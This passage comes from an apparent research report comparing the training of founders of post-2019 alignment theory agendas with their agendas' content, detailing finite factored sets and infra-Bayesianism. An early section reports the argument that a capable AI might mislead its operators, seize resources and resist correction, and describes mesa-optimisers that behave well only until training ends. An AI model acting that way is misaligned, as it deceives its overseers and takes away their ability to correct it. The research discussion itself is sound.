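# Disciplinary backgrounds of the founders of alignment theory agendas begun after 2019

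## Agent foundations and how the nine agendas are compared

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Many researchers work on it experimentally by training a model, testing how it behaves and changing the training. A smaller group works on theory, using mathematics or conceptual argument to try to establish what a capable system would do and when people could rightly trust it. An alignment theory agenda is a sustained programme of this theoretical research.

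Several such agendas have appeared since 2020. Their founders trained in physics, pure mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning, and some came up through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. If these backgrounds explain the theories, physicists should have brought physics to the problem and people from MIRI should have continued MIRI's ideas. One can check this by looking at which older bodies of work each agenda drew on and how much of MIRI's programme it kept.

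Agent foundations is MIRI's attempt to work out mathematically what an ideal reasoning and acting system is before anyone builds one. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the programme as an overview paper with six supporting papers. The programme got its name in July 2016, when MIRI retitled the overview to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. MIRI said the second agenda took a different approach to the same problem, so from then on agent foundations was only part of the institute's work.

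Much of the programme developed on internet forums, mainly LessWrong, a public discussion site about human reasoning whose community is known as the rationalists, and its more specialised sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Some of the programme's central ideas first appeared there as posts. For example, Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever plan its earlier self would have committed to, in a 2009 LessWrong post. Publishing on these sites doesn't require a degree or an academic job, which is one reason to consider a founder's community separately from their education.

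### Expected utility, Bayesian updating and coherence

Agent foundations starts from the classical account of rational choice, which treats what an agent wants and what it believes as two separate things. A utility function stands for the wants. It gives every possible outcome a number, and the number is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome will follow an action, it takes an average, weighting each outcome by its probability:

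EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over the outcomes o that might follow it, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. An even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, which is more than a certain utility of 4. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser.

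The beliefs take the form of a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world, and the agent revises them by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to two thirds. After a second heads, it rises to four fifths.

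The usual argument that an agent should be like this rests on a coherence theorem, roughly that an agent that avoids certain losses must behave as if it maximised expected utility. The losses are easiest to see when preferences are circular. For example, an agent might prefer a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana, and be willing to pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple and ten dollars, it will pay a dollar to trade the apple for a cherry, another to trade the cherry for a banana, and a third to trade the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again, but only seven dollars. After two more rounds, it has one dollar left.

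The counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. An agent that assigns a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects exactly one dollar, so it loses 20 cents either way.

The theorems establish more than these examples do, but they also require more assumptions than the examples suggest. A ranking without circles does not by itself provide numbers that an agent can average by probability. To derive those numbers, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had to add conditions on how the agent treats gambles and assume that it can compare any two options. An agent that has no preference between a banana and a cherry does not fall into the trap above. A coherence theorem therefore gives a reason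 to model a very capable agent as an expected utility maximiser, but a critic can accept the mathematics and still deny that real systems meet the conditions.

### The 2014 agenda and "Embedded Agency"

This report bases its account of agent foundations on two texts. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), is written for readers who grant that AI systems may one day surpass human reasoning. They argue that such a system would by default have reasons to take resources that people use, mislead its operators and resist correction, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Building an aligned system requires making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, ensuring that it cooperates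 when its programmers correct their mistakes, and specifying goals worth pursuing.

Most of the paper concerns reliability. Its main example is a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which was set to design an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features the engineers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein infer that good behaviour in tests does not settle how a far more capable system will behave outside them. They argue that people also need a formal understanding of what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system solves it. Work on the "why" has to wait until such systems exist, but work on the "what" can begin at once. They compare this to chess, where Claude Shannon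 described an ideal player in 1950 in terms of game trees and backtracking. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of one it would be hard to justify confidence in the shortcuts that a practical chess program takes.

The other text began as a series of illustrated posts. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) opened the series in October 2018. The full version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can alter herself.

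Standard theory describes agents like Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It cannot run on any computer, but Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned that it has to be far larger than the environment it learns about, and stands outside it. They call such agents dualistic.

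An agent runs into trouble when it is part of what it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If an agent is certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the formula for the expected utility of the five divides by zero. An agent that works by proof can even end up taking the five. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, and takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more. If it could prove the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The half about the ten would then be true as well, because in logic a false condition implies anything. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove that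 a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Learning poses a different problem. Many guarantees for Bayesian reasoners assume realizability, which means that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start. An agent smaller than the world cannot hold an exact model of it. It will still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong.

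This criticism comes from inside the programme. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked in 2014 what learning problem an agent faces when its environment contains and computes it, and Demski and Garrabrant describe their own problems as largely a "refactoring" of that earlier list. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since set out to prove, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that the failures commonly alleged against AIXI do occur, working mainly with a variant that treats its own actions as part of what it predicts. A founder who writes that real agents do not stand outside the world, or that AIXI is a poor model of them, is therefore repeating MIRI's position, and that claim alone does not mark a departure from agent foundations.

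### Five working commitments

What would count as a departure, then? Neither text lists its own assumptions. The following five are a reading of the two together:

1. The object of study is an idealised agent.
2. A utility function describes the agent's aims.
3. A probability distribution describes its beliefs.
4. The theorist can set aside the training process that produced it.
5. Theory comes before experiment.

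There is plenty of evidence that agent foundations studies idealised agents. Soares and Fallenstein define decision theory as the study of idealised decision-making procedures, and hold that a general theory of reliable decisions would be useful even if nobody could implement it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that an abstract model would never run on a machine, and they side with the theorist, who replies that running it was never the point. They want to replace Alexei, an agent separate from its environment, with Emmy, an agent that is part of its environment, but Emmy is also an idealisation.

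The technical part of Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda begins by encoding a set of preferences as a utility function, then evaluating how much expected utility the agent would obtain. They call this easy only in theory, but the difficulties they raise concern the model of the world and the meaning of "would obtain", rather than the utility function. Even when they want an agent that lets people switch it off, they ask whether some utility function could make it indifferent to the switch. Demski and Garrabrant relax the maximising more than the utility function. For instance, they discuss quantilisers, which still score actions but choose at random among the top few per cent from a trusted range, to avoid pushing an imperfect measure to its extreme.

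Probability fits MIRI's work less easily, because ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein point out that somebody may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know where the ball will come out. They stay within probability theory, looking for a suitable distribution over logical sentences that a limited reasoner could approximate. Demski and Garrabrant go further and call embedded agents non-Bayesian. They point to logical induction, a MIRI method that demands protection only against Dutch books that can be found by quick computation. The agent's degrees of belief are still numbers. On a fair reading, then, MIRI is committed to representing beliefs as probabilities, and a founder who gives up only Bayes' rule has not gone beyond MIRI.

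The idea that the training process can be set aside is the least secure of the five, because neither text states it as a principle and it has to be inferred from what they leave out. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page that presents the 2014 papers, gives a reason for the omission: little is known about how future systems will work, so research should supply basic concepts that are likely to help whatever the design. There are exceptions. Soares and Fallenstein think an agent will have to learn human values from training data, and worry that one trained on pictures of happy people might go on to build smiling puppets. Demski and Garrabrant devote a chapter to the danger that a search process finds a solution which is itself an optimiser with aims of its own (a mesa-optimiser), and which behaves well only until training ends. But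 they discuss search in general, without reference to any network architecture, data set or learning rule. When they ask how long one must watch a program before trusting it, they reason about all programs of a given length.

Agent foundations explicitly puts theory first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that technologies have often been applied before they were understood in theory, but argue that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can cost lives. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science rather than engineering, and hope to spare future developers from relying heavily on trial and error. When the agenda appeared, one reader commenting on LessWrong under *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. The reader thought that safety and capability would have to develop together,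 and that even a primitive prototype helped greatly in thinking about safety.

The objection has grown stronger with time. The reason MIRI gave in 2014 was that it did not know how future systems would be designed. Founders who wrote in 2022 or 2024 already had large neural networks to examine. If they studied trained networks and ran experiments on them, that may be because of when they wrote and may have little to do with their disciplinary backgrounds.

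### How the agendas are scored

Each agenda is scored only on its founding text, the first paper or series of posts that sets it out as a programme. For each of the five commitments, an agenda scores 0 if it keeps the commitment, 1 if it revises it by putting something else in the same role, and 2 if it drops it. On belief, for example, an agenda scores 1 if it represents belief by some mathematical object other than a single probability distribution, and 2 if it explains what a system does without ascribing beliefs to it. The departure score is the sum of the five scores and runs from 0 to 10.

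If a founding text doesn't mention one of MIRI's commitments, this report counts the agenda as keeping it, unless the text replaces it with something that serves the same purpose. The reason is that a paper on one mathematical question has no need to restate a whole philosophy. As a result, narrow papers will seem closer to MIRI's views than broad ones.

The total also wrongly treats the commitments as equal and independent. Anyone who replaces the idealised agent with a trained network will almost certainly bring the training process back in too, so what is really one decision can score up to four points. A gap of one or two points between agendas therefore means little. All the coding is this reference's own judgement, and a careful reader of the same texts could well place some agendas differently.

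The other measure compares an agenda's outside ancestors with its founders' formal training. An outside ancestor is a body of work from outside alignment that supplies a definition, theorem or method in the founding text. It matches if it belongs to a founder's field of formal training, which is the field of the highest degree the founder had completed when the text appeared. For example, a theorem from statistical physics matches for a founder with a doctorate in physics but not for one with a doctorate in computer science. If an agenda has several founders, a match with any of them is enough, so larger teams are more likely to have matches.

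A founder's formal training is distinct from their route into alignment work, which may have been through MIRI and the rationalist forums, a university, or an AI laboratory. The "MIRI tradition", for example, is a community whose members studied many different subjects. If a mathematician who worked at MIRI stays close to agent foundations, the mathematics and the institute could each explain it, and only a comparison with mathematicians who arrived by another route can help to separate the two explanations. Agendas whose founders have similar training therefore appear side by side below.

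### The choice of agendas

Reviews by members of the field are the obvious place to look for cases. An early example, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, has a table listing the problem each approach addresses, the size of its team and often its starting date. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) says that most existing overviews were too old to use, and that the field had no common knowledge of which projects people had abandoned or merely renamed.

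That review became annual. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* describes the edition for the year to 30 November 2025, which covers about 70 agendas and 800 links, up from roughly 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers searched papers and forum posts, sorted them with some help from language models and a full pass by hand, and asked 50 researchers to check the draft. They call an agenda a "messy many-to-many relation" between papers and organisations. The work in an agenda may share a method, an aim, or simply a leader and collaborators.

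This review is the best source for finding agendas, but it is much less useful for comparing founders. The 2025 edition groups work by type of solution, and its makers describe the entries as "less charisma-based" than before, so a programme that one person started can lose its separate entry and share a heading with unrelated work. They also redraw the categories every year, which makes it hard to follow an agenda between editions. The review covers only public work, mostly work already written up as a paper or post, and its makers warn that omission is little indication of a researcher's relevance.

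Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) tags each agenda with the problems, out of 13, that it might help to solve. Twenty-nine agendas address the risk that goals learned in training fail to carry over to new situations, and 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values. Two agendas can share a tag but no mathematics, and the tags don't record who founded an agenda or what the founder had studied. Official surveys are no more useful for comparing founders' backgrounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges the field by research task, such as risk assessment, specification and verification.

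The comparison covers nine agendas, in order of their founding texts:

- infra-Bayesianism: *Introduction to the Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020)
- finite factored sets: *Finite Factored Sets* (2021)
- natural abstractions: *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021)
- brain-like AGI safety (AGI is artificial general intelligence): *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022)
- shard theory: *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022)
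- heuristic arguments: *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022)
- singular learning theory: *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023)
- computational mechanics: *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024)
- Scientist AI: *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)

All nine agendas rely on a mathematical or conceptual theory, have a founding text from 2020 or later, and have founders whose training can be confirmed on a first-hand page. Within those limits, they were chosen for variety. They come from MIRI's circle and from each of the four academic fields, with more than one from a field where possible. Because the list is not a random sample, it does not show how common physicists or mathematicians are in alignment theory.

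Each agenda is dated from the year somebody made it an alignment programme, because the mathematics is often much older. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics, for example, were both academic subjects long before 2020. Infra-Bayesianism is hard to date because it grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a plan for a mathematical theory of agents that learn, which she published in 2018 and which is too early to include. Infra-Bayesianism is included as a separate agenda because it has its own founding text from 2020 and a new mathematical object at its centre. This decision is open to dispute, since some of the choices that the scoring attributes to 2020 may date from 2018. Treating infra-Bayesianism as part of the older agenda would leave eight cases, with one fewer from MIRI's circle.

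## Two agendas developed with MIRI's support: finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism

Of the agendas compared, finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism had the closest ties to MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, who started finite factored sets, was a MIRI researcher and co-wrote "Embedded Agency". Vanessa Kosoy, who started infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, was a MIRI research associate. Both agendas begin with a problem that arises because an agent is part of the world. Garrabrant began with the problem that an agent's picture of what will happen seems to come both before and after the events themselves. The problem for Kosoy and Appel was that the true world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses an agent can hold.

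### Garrabrant and the problem of time

Garrabrant has a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA, where he studied combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. He then went to MIRI, according to *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers. The founding text, *Finite Factored Sets*, is the transcript of a talk he gave for LessWrong in May 2021. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), a paper MIRI supported, gave the full definitions and proofs a few months later.

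The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, illustrates the problem with the board game Go. A player imagines the result of a move and chooses the move because of it, and the move then brings the result about. If the imagined result and the real one are the same thing, the move and the result cause each other. Garrabrant avoids this loop by treating the imagined result as a less detailed version of the real one, so that it can come earlier. For this he needs a theory of time in which some variables are simplified copies of others.

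Judea Pearl's causal graphs are the usual tool for such questions. Each variable is a point on the graph, and an arrow runs from a variable to whatever depends on it. Pearl showed that statistics can sometimes determine the direction of the arrows. Garrabrant takes this result as his model, but he objects that Pearl's method needs somebody to supply the variables. Five yes-or-no variables describe 32 possible worlds, but a person who had only the 32 worlds and their probabilities wouldn't know which five variables to use. If someone starts with the wrong variables, good reasoning afterwards may not help.

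The part of Pearl's theory that infers time from statistics works poorly when variables are functions of one another. This makes it hard to avoid the choice by including every variable definable on the 32 worlds, since many of them would be related in this way. For the same reason, that part of the theory can't represent the Go player's prediction as a simplified copy of the outcome.

### Factors, histories and "before"

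For Garrabrant, a variable is just a way of dividing the possible worlds into groups. Take the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. "Is it small or large?" divides them into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and "is it even or odd?" divides them into {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Each pair of answers picks out exactly one number: the small odd number, for instance, is 1. A set of questions with this property is a factorisation, and each question in it is a factor. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations. The remaining definitions all build on this:

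- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which one can work out its value.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- A variable X is before a variable Y if the history of X lies inside the history of Y. It is strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains something more.

Garrabrant compares a history to a past light cone, the region of space and time from which something could have influenced an event. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The factors are the cells at the start. A later cell's history is the patch of starting cells that determines whether it is alive, and it gets larger with each step. One cell is before another if its history lies inside the other's.

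Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. He calls this the fundamental theorem and also proves a version for conditional independence. Since people can measure independence in data, they can use the theorem to learn about histories, and from histories they can infer an order in time.

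### An order in time from two bits

The simplest case needs only two bits, the one a sender transmits over a noisy line and the one that arrives. Their XOR is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so it records whether the line made an error. Suppose the sender transmits a 1 in 80% of cases, and the line flips one bit in ten, whatever its value.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
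| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |

Now imagine an observer who has the table but doesn't know the story behind it. The observer can calculate that the bits differ a tenth of the time when the first bit is 0 (0.02 out of 0.20) and also when it is 1 (0.08 out of 0.80). The first bit is therefore independent of the XOR. The two bits are not independent of each other, and from that fact alone Pearl's method can't tell which came first. Garrabrant's argument goes further:

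1. The first bit and the XOR are independent, so the observer takes them to be orthogonal. Their histories share no factor.
2. The second bit and the XOR together determine the first bit. Every factor in the first bit's history must therefore be in the history of the second bit or of the XOR. Step 1 rules out the XOR, so the first bit's history lies inside the second bit's.
3. The first bit and the second bit together determine the XOR. By the same reasoning, the XOR's history lies inside the second bit's.
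4. The XOR varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the second bit's history but not in the first bit's. The first bit is therefore strictly before the second.

This is the right answer. The world settled the transmitted bit and the error separately, and the received bit followed from the two.

Step 1 is the problem. The fundamental theorem is about independence in every suitable distribution, but an observer has only one distribution, in which two variables may be independent by coincidence. If the sender transmits 0 and 1 equally often, the received bit is also independent of the error, and the same four steps would place the second bit strictly before the first, contradicting the original conclusion. A similar problem arises if the line flips half of the bits, so the argument works only when the first bit and the XOR are both biased.

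Garrabrant answers that the inference is meant for distributions "in general position", meaning those without special numerical coincidences. Most possible distributions meet this condition. But he concedes that the framework has no reasonable way to treat four equally likely worlds, a case he expects to come up often in logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. For such data, he hopes to ask only which structures are consistent with it. Because fair coins are ordinary examples, this is the most serious objection to the theory as a method of inference, and Garrabrant so far has only a plan for answering it.

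Filan raised a different worry during the talk. He took a chain of three yes-or-no variables, where each influences the next, and tried to make each variable a factor. This doesn't work because factors have to be independent and these variables are not. Garrabrant replied that the factors should be the value of the first variable, the rule that turns the first value into the second, and the rule that turns the second into the third. There are four possible rules at each stage, which makes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations behind the eight observable worlds. Garrabrant therefore no longer has to assume a list of variables, but he has to allow for hidden factors. He doesn't know whether a computer could always determine which orders in time follow from a set of independence facts, because there are infinitely many hidden structures to consider.

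### What finite factored sets owe to Pearl and to combinatorics

Garrabrant modeled the whole theory on Pearl's work. In his paper, factored sets replace Pearl's graphs, and orthogonality replaces the condition that two points on a graph have no common ancestor. Conditional orthogonality replaces d-separation, Pearl's test for when some variables make others irrelevant to each other. Pearl's work comes from computer science and statistics, which are not the field of Garrabrant's doctorate.

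Garrabrant's training in combinatorics does match this work. He asks how many factorisations a set can have, which is a typical combinatorial question. A set of four elements has 4, a set of six has 61 and a set of eight has 1,681, while a set with a prime number of elements has only one. He was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where combinatorialists look up such numbers, didn't have this sequence, and he added it in April 2021. In the talk he says he chose a "combinatorialist aesthetic" over category theory, partly so that listeners would need less background.

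The match is real but easy to overstate. The proofs compare finite sets of factors, but the theory of time doesn't depend on counting the factorisations. The agenda grew out of Pearl's work on causal inference and would not exist without it.

Garrabrant's previous project, Cartesian frames, used a different branch of mathematics. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts open to an agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of act and state. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver who values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. If she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, she has a new frame with an extra row for that road, and a mathematical map links the old frame to the new one. Such maps can also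 represent one agent as part of another, as a sales department is part of a corporation.

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians mostly study in category theory, the study of maps between structures. Garrabrant first published them on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020, and he describes factored sets as their successor. He was dissatisfied that a frame takes the split between agent and environment as given. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without the labels marking one factor as the agent and the other as the environment. Chu spaces don't count as an ancestor here because they belong to the earlier project, but Garrabrant's use of them shows that he was willing to go outside combinatorics when he thought another kind of mathematics suited the problem.

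### How far finite factored sets depart from agent foundations

Finite factored sets have a departure score of 0. On the first commitment, the theory concerns possible worlds in general, and its agents are ideal ones that choose freely among their options. The talk offers no replacement for the utility function. Garrabrant's later paper marks off the part of the world an agent cares about, but doesn't present this as an alternative to utility. The score on belief is less certain. Garrabrant says he likes to "push all the probability away" and reason about orthogonality, which need not come from probabilities. Still, when his observer learns from data, the data take the form of a probability distribution, so the agenda keeps MIRI's view, though another reader might score it 1. Training processes play no part in the theory. The agenda also puts theory before experiment. Garrabrant says he does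 "weird math and philosophy" to be less confused about agents, and hopes that a better account of concepts will eventually help people see what AI systems are doing.

Garrabrant later moved away from expected utility. His LessWrong posts on "geometric rationality" explore a geometric average, which multiplies possible outcomes instead of adding them. An even chance of 1 or 9 has an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric average of 3. The posts came after the founding text, so they don't affect its score. But Garrabrant had the same doctorate when he wrote both, so his training can't explain why he questioned expected utility in the posts but not in the 2021 text.

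### Kosoy, Appel and a world outside the hypotheses

AXRP also interviewed Kosoy, and introduced her as a MIRI research associate who had worked in software engineering for over 15 years and had begun alignment research about five years earlier. Neither her degree nor Appel's is confirmed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lists Kosoy under the Faculty of Mathematics at the Technion in Israel and Appel under the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, but these affiliations don't show what either of them studied. Infra-Bayesianism therefore doesn't meet the comparison's requirement of confirmed training. It can still have a departure score, but it can't count for or against the idea that founders borrow from the field of their degree.

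Appel posts under the name Diffractor. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Vanessa Kosoy write that Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and filled in the proof sketches. The project continues Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims for algorithms with mathematical guarantees. Kosoy thinks the usual theory of learning assumes something false about the world, which would make its guarantees of little use.

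The false assumption is realizability, the requirement that the true world be among the agent's hypotheses, which Demski and Garrabrant had already questioned. Kosoy describes the problem as one of computation, because an agent can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself. She says a Bayesian agent has a "dogmatic belief" that the world is simple to compute, since it gives probability zero to everything else.

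In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every second bit might be 0 while the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A single probability distribution has to make some prediction about the other bits. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0. Filan asked why one couldn't just average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself a single distribution, so it also makes definite predictions about the bits that the agent knows nothing about.

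The agent still has a Bayesian prior, but over sets of distributions. It also still needs one of its hypotheses to be true, though a hypothesis can now be true by getting one feature of the world right. Kosoy and Appel's results depend on this assumption, which is much weaker than realizability.

### The worst-case rule

An agent with a set of distributions can't calculate one expected utility for each choice. Infra-Bayesianism uses the lowest:

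E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all μ in Ψ

Here Ψ is the set of distributions, μ is any one of them, and f is the reward. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent picks the choice with the highest worst case. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. It can bet on rain, bet on dry weather, or take a sure 4. Either bet pays 10 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

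| Choice | Value if chance of rain is 0.3 | Value if chance of rain is 0.7 | Worst case | Value to a Bayesian at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Bet on dry weather | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sure payment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent who follows the worst-case rule takes the guaranteed 4. A Bayesian who settles on a probability of 0.5 takes either bet instead, because each has an expected value of 5.

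In this example, an agent that could toss a fair coin to choose between the bets would win half the time on average, whatever the chance of rain, and so guarantee itself 5. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out by considering only agents that don't randomise. They treat a coin as an object in the environment, which might be biased, missing or readable by a predictor. The example also shows how the worst-case rule differs from expected utility, since it values each bet at 3 but a fair toss between them at 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require a toss between two equally good options to be worth the same as either. An infra-Bayesian rejects that requirement and so isn't bound by their theorem.

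### Learning without regretting the plan

So far this is ordinary imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory that uses sets of distributions. Appel and Kosoy had to extend it to describe how such an agent should learn. If the agent simply updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that was best by its own standards.

Their example has a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second, so the agent should do that. The plan for heads then has these average rewards before the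 toss:

| If the coin lands heads, say | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates in the obvious way, either answer scores 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan. To fix this, the agent must remember what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and add those amounts back. It then recovers the numbers in the table and says "tails".

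The basic object of infra-Bayesianism is therefore a set of pairs, each with a probability part and a number for the rewards on the branches that didn't happen. Appel and Kosoy added this number to imprecise probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies it as the reason infra-Bayesianism is more than an application of existing theory.

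The rule also gives an answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that MIRI researchers have often discussed. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which always holds $1,000. Appel and Kosoy model this with two environments, one for each prediction, and give the agent an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it proves the prediction wrong. The worst case for the agent is then always an environment in which the prediction is right. The least it can get is a million dollars if it plans to take one box and $1,000 if it plans to take both, so it takes only the closed box.

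An infinite reward for surprising a predictor looks designed to get the desired answer, and the founding post says that the simple version doesn't quite work and needs repair. Appel later commented on the post that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

### Older ideas behind infra-Bayesianism

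*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the sets of distributions to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called them credal sets, and the statistician Peter Walley, who built a general theory around them. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the decision rule from axioms in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. The standard of success comes from learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how quickly an algorithm can learn.

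In the interview, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as built on imprecise probability and says the main novelty is the link to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. But she also says she had read little about imprecise probability when she had the idea, and had probably only heard of it in outline. So even a confirmed degree in mathematics wouldn't show that she learned imprecise probability as a student.

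### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An obvious objection to the rule is that the world is not usually adversarial, so an agent that always prepares for the worst will turn down good bets, as in the rain example. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy", and answer that Murphy is only a way of calculating a guarantee. If no real opponent exists, the agent will do better than the guarantee.

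This alone is not much comfort, since an agent that takes the sure 4 gets 4 however kind the weather is. Appel and Kosoy have a stronger reply, which depends on learning. They measure an agent by its regret, the gap between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start that a hypothesis was true:

regret = T × (highest guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward)

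T is the number of rounds, and the formula uses the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. In the rain example, the guarantee is 4 a round, so an agent that earns an average total of 370 over 100 rounds has a regret of 30.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable one allows. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.65 every day, and the agent also has the hypothesis that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Both hypotheses are true, but the narrower one guarantees 6 a round from betting on rain, so an agent with low regret will come to earn about 6. This answers the objection as long as the agent has the narrower hypothesis, but an agent without it may go on taking 4 forever.

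### From the 2020 posts to algorithms

The programme's 2025 paper contains results that other learning theorists can compare with their own. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how much reward an agent must give up while learning which hypothesis is true. In one motivating example, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it may react to it in ways that only a set of distributions can capture.

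For one standard problem, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states over T episodes, Appel and Kosoy's bound on regret grows with √T, while the best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). When T is one million, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The new bound increases faster with the number of states, so it is better only once there are enough episodes. For a second problem, robust linear bandits, they reduce the dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z.

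These results concern how much experience an agent needs, not how long it needs to compute. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for the first problem is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast one with a similar bound exists. This matters a good deal because the theory was originally motivated by agents' inability to compute with a complete model of the world.

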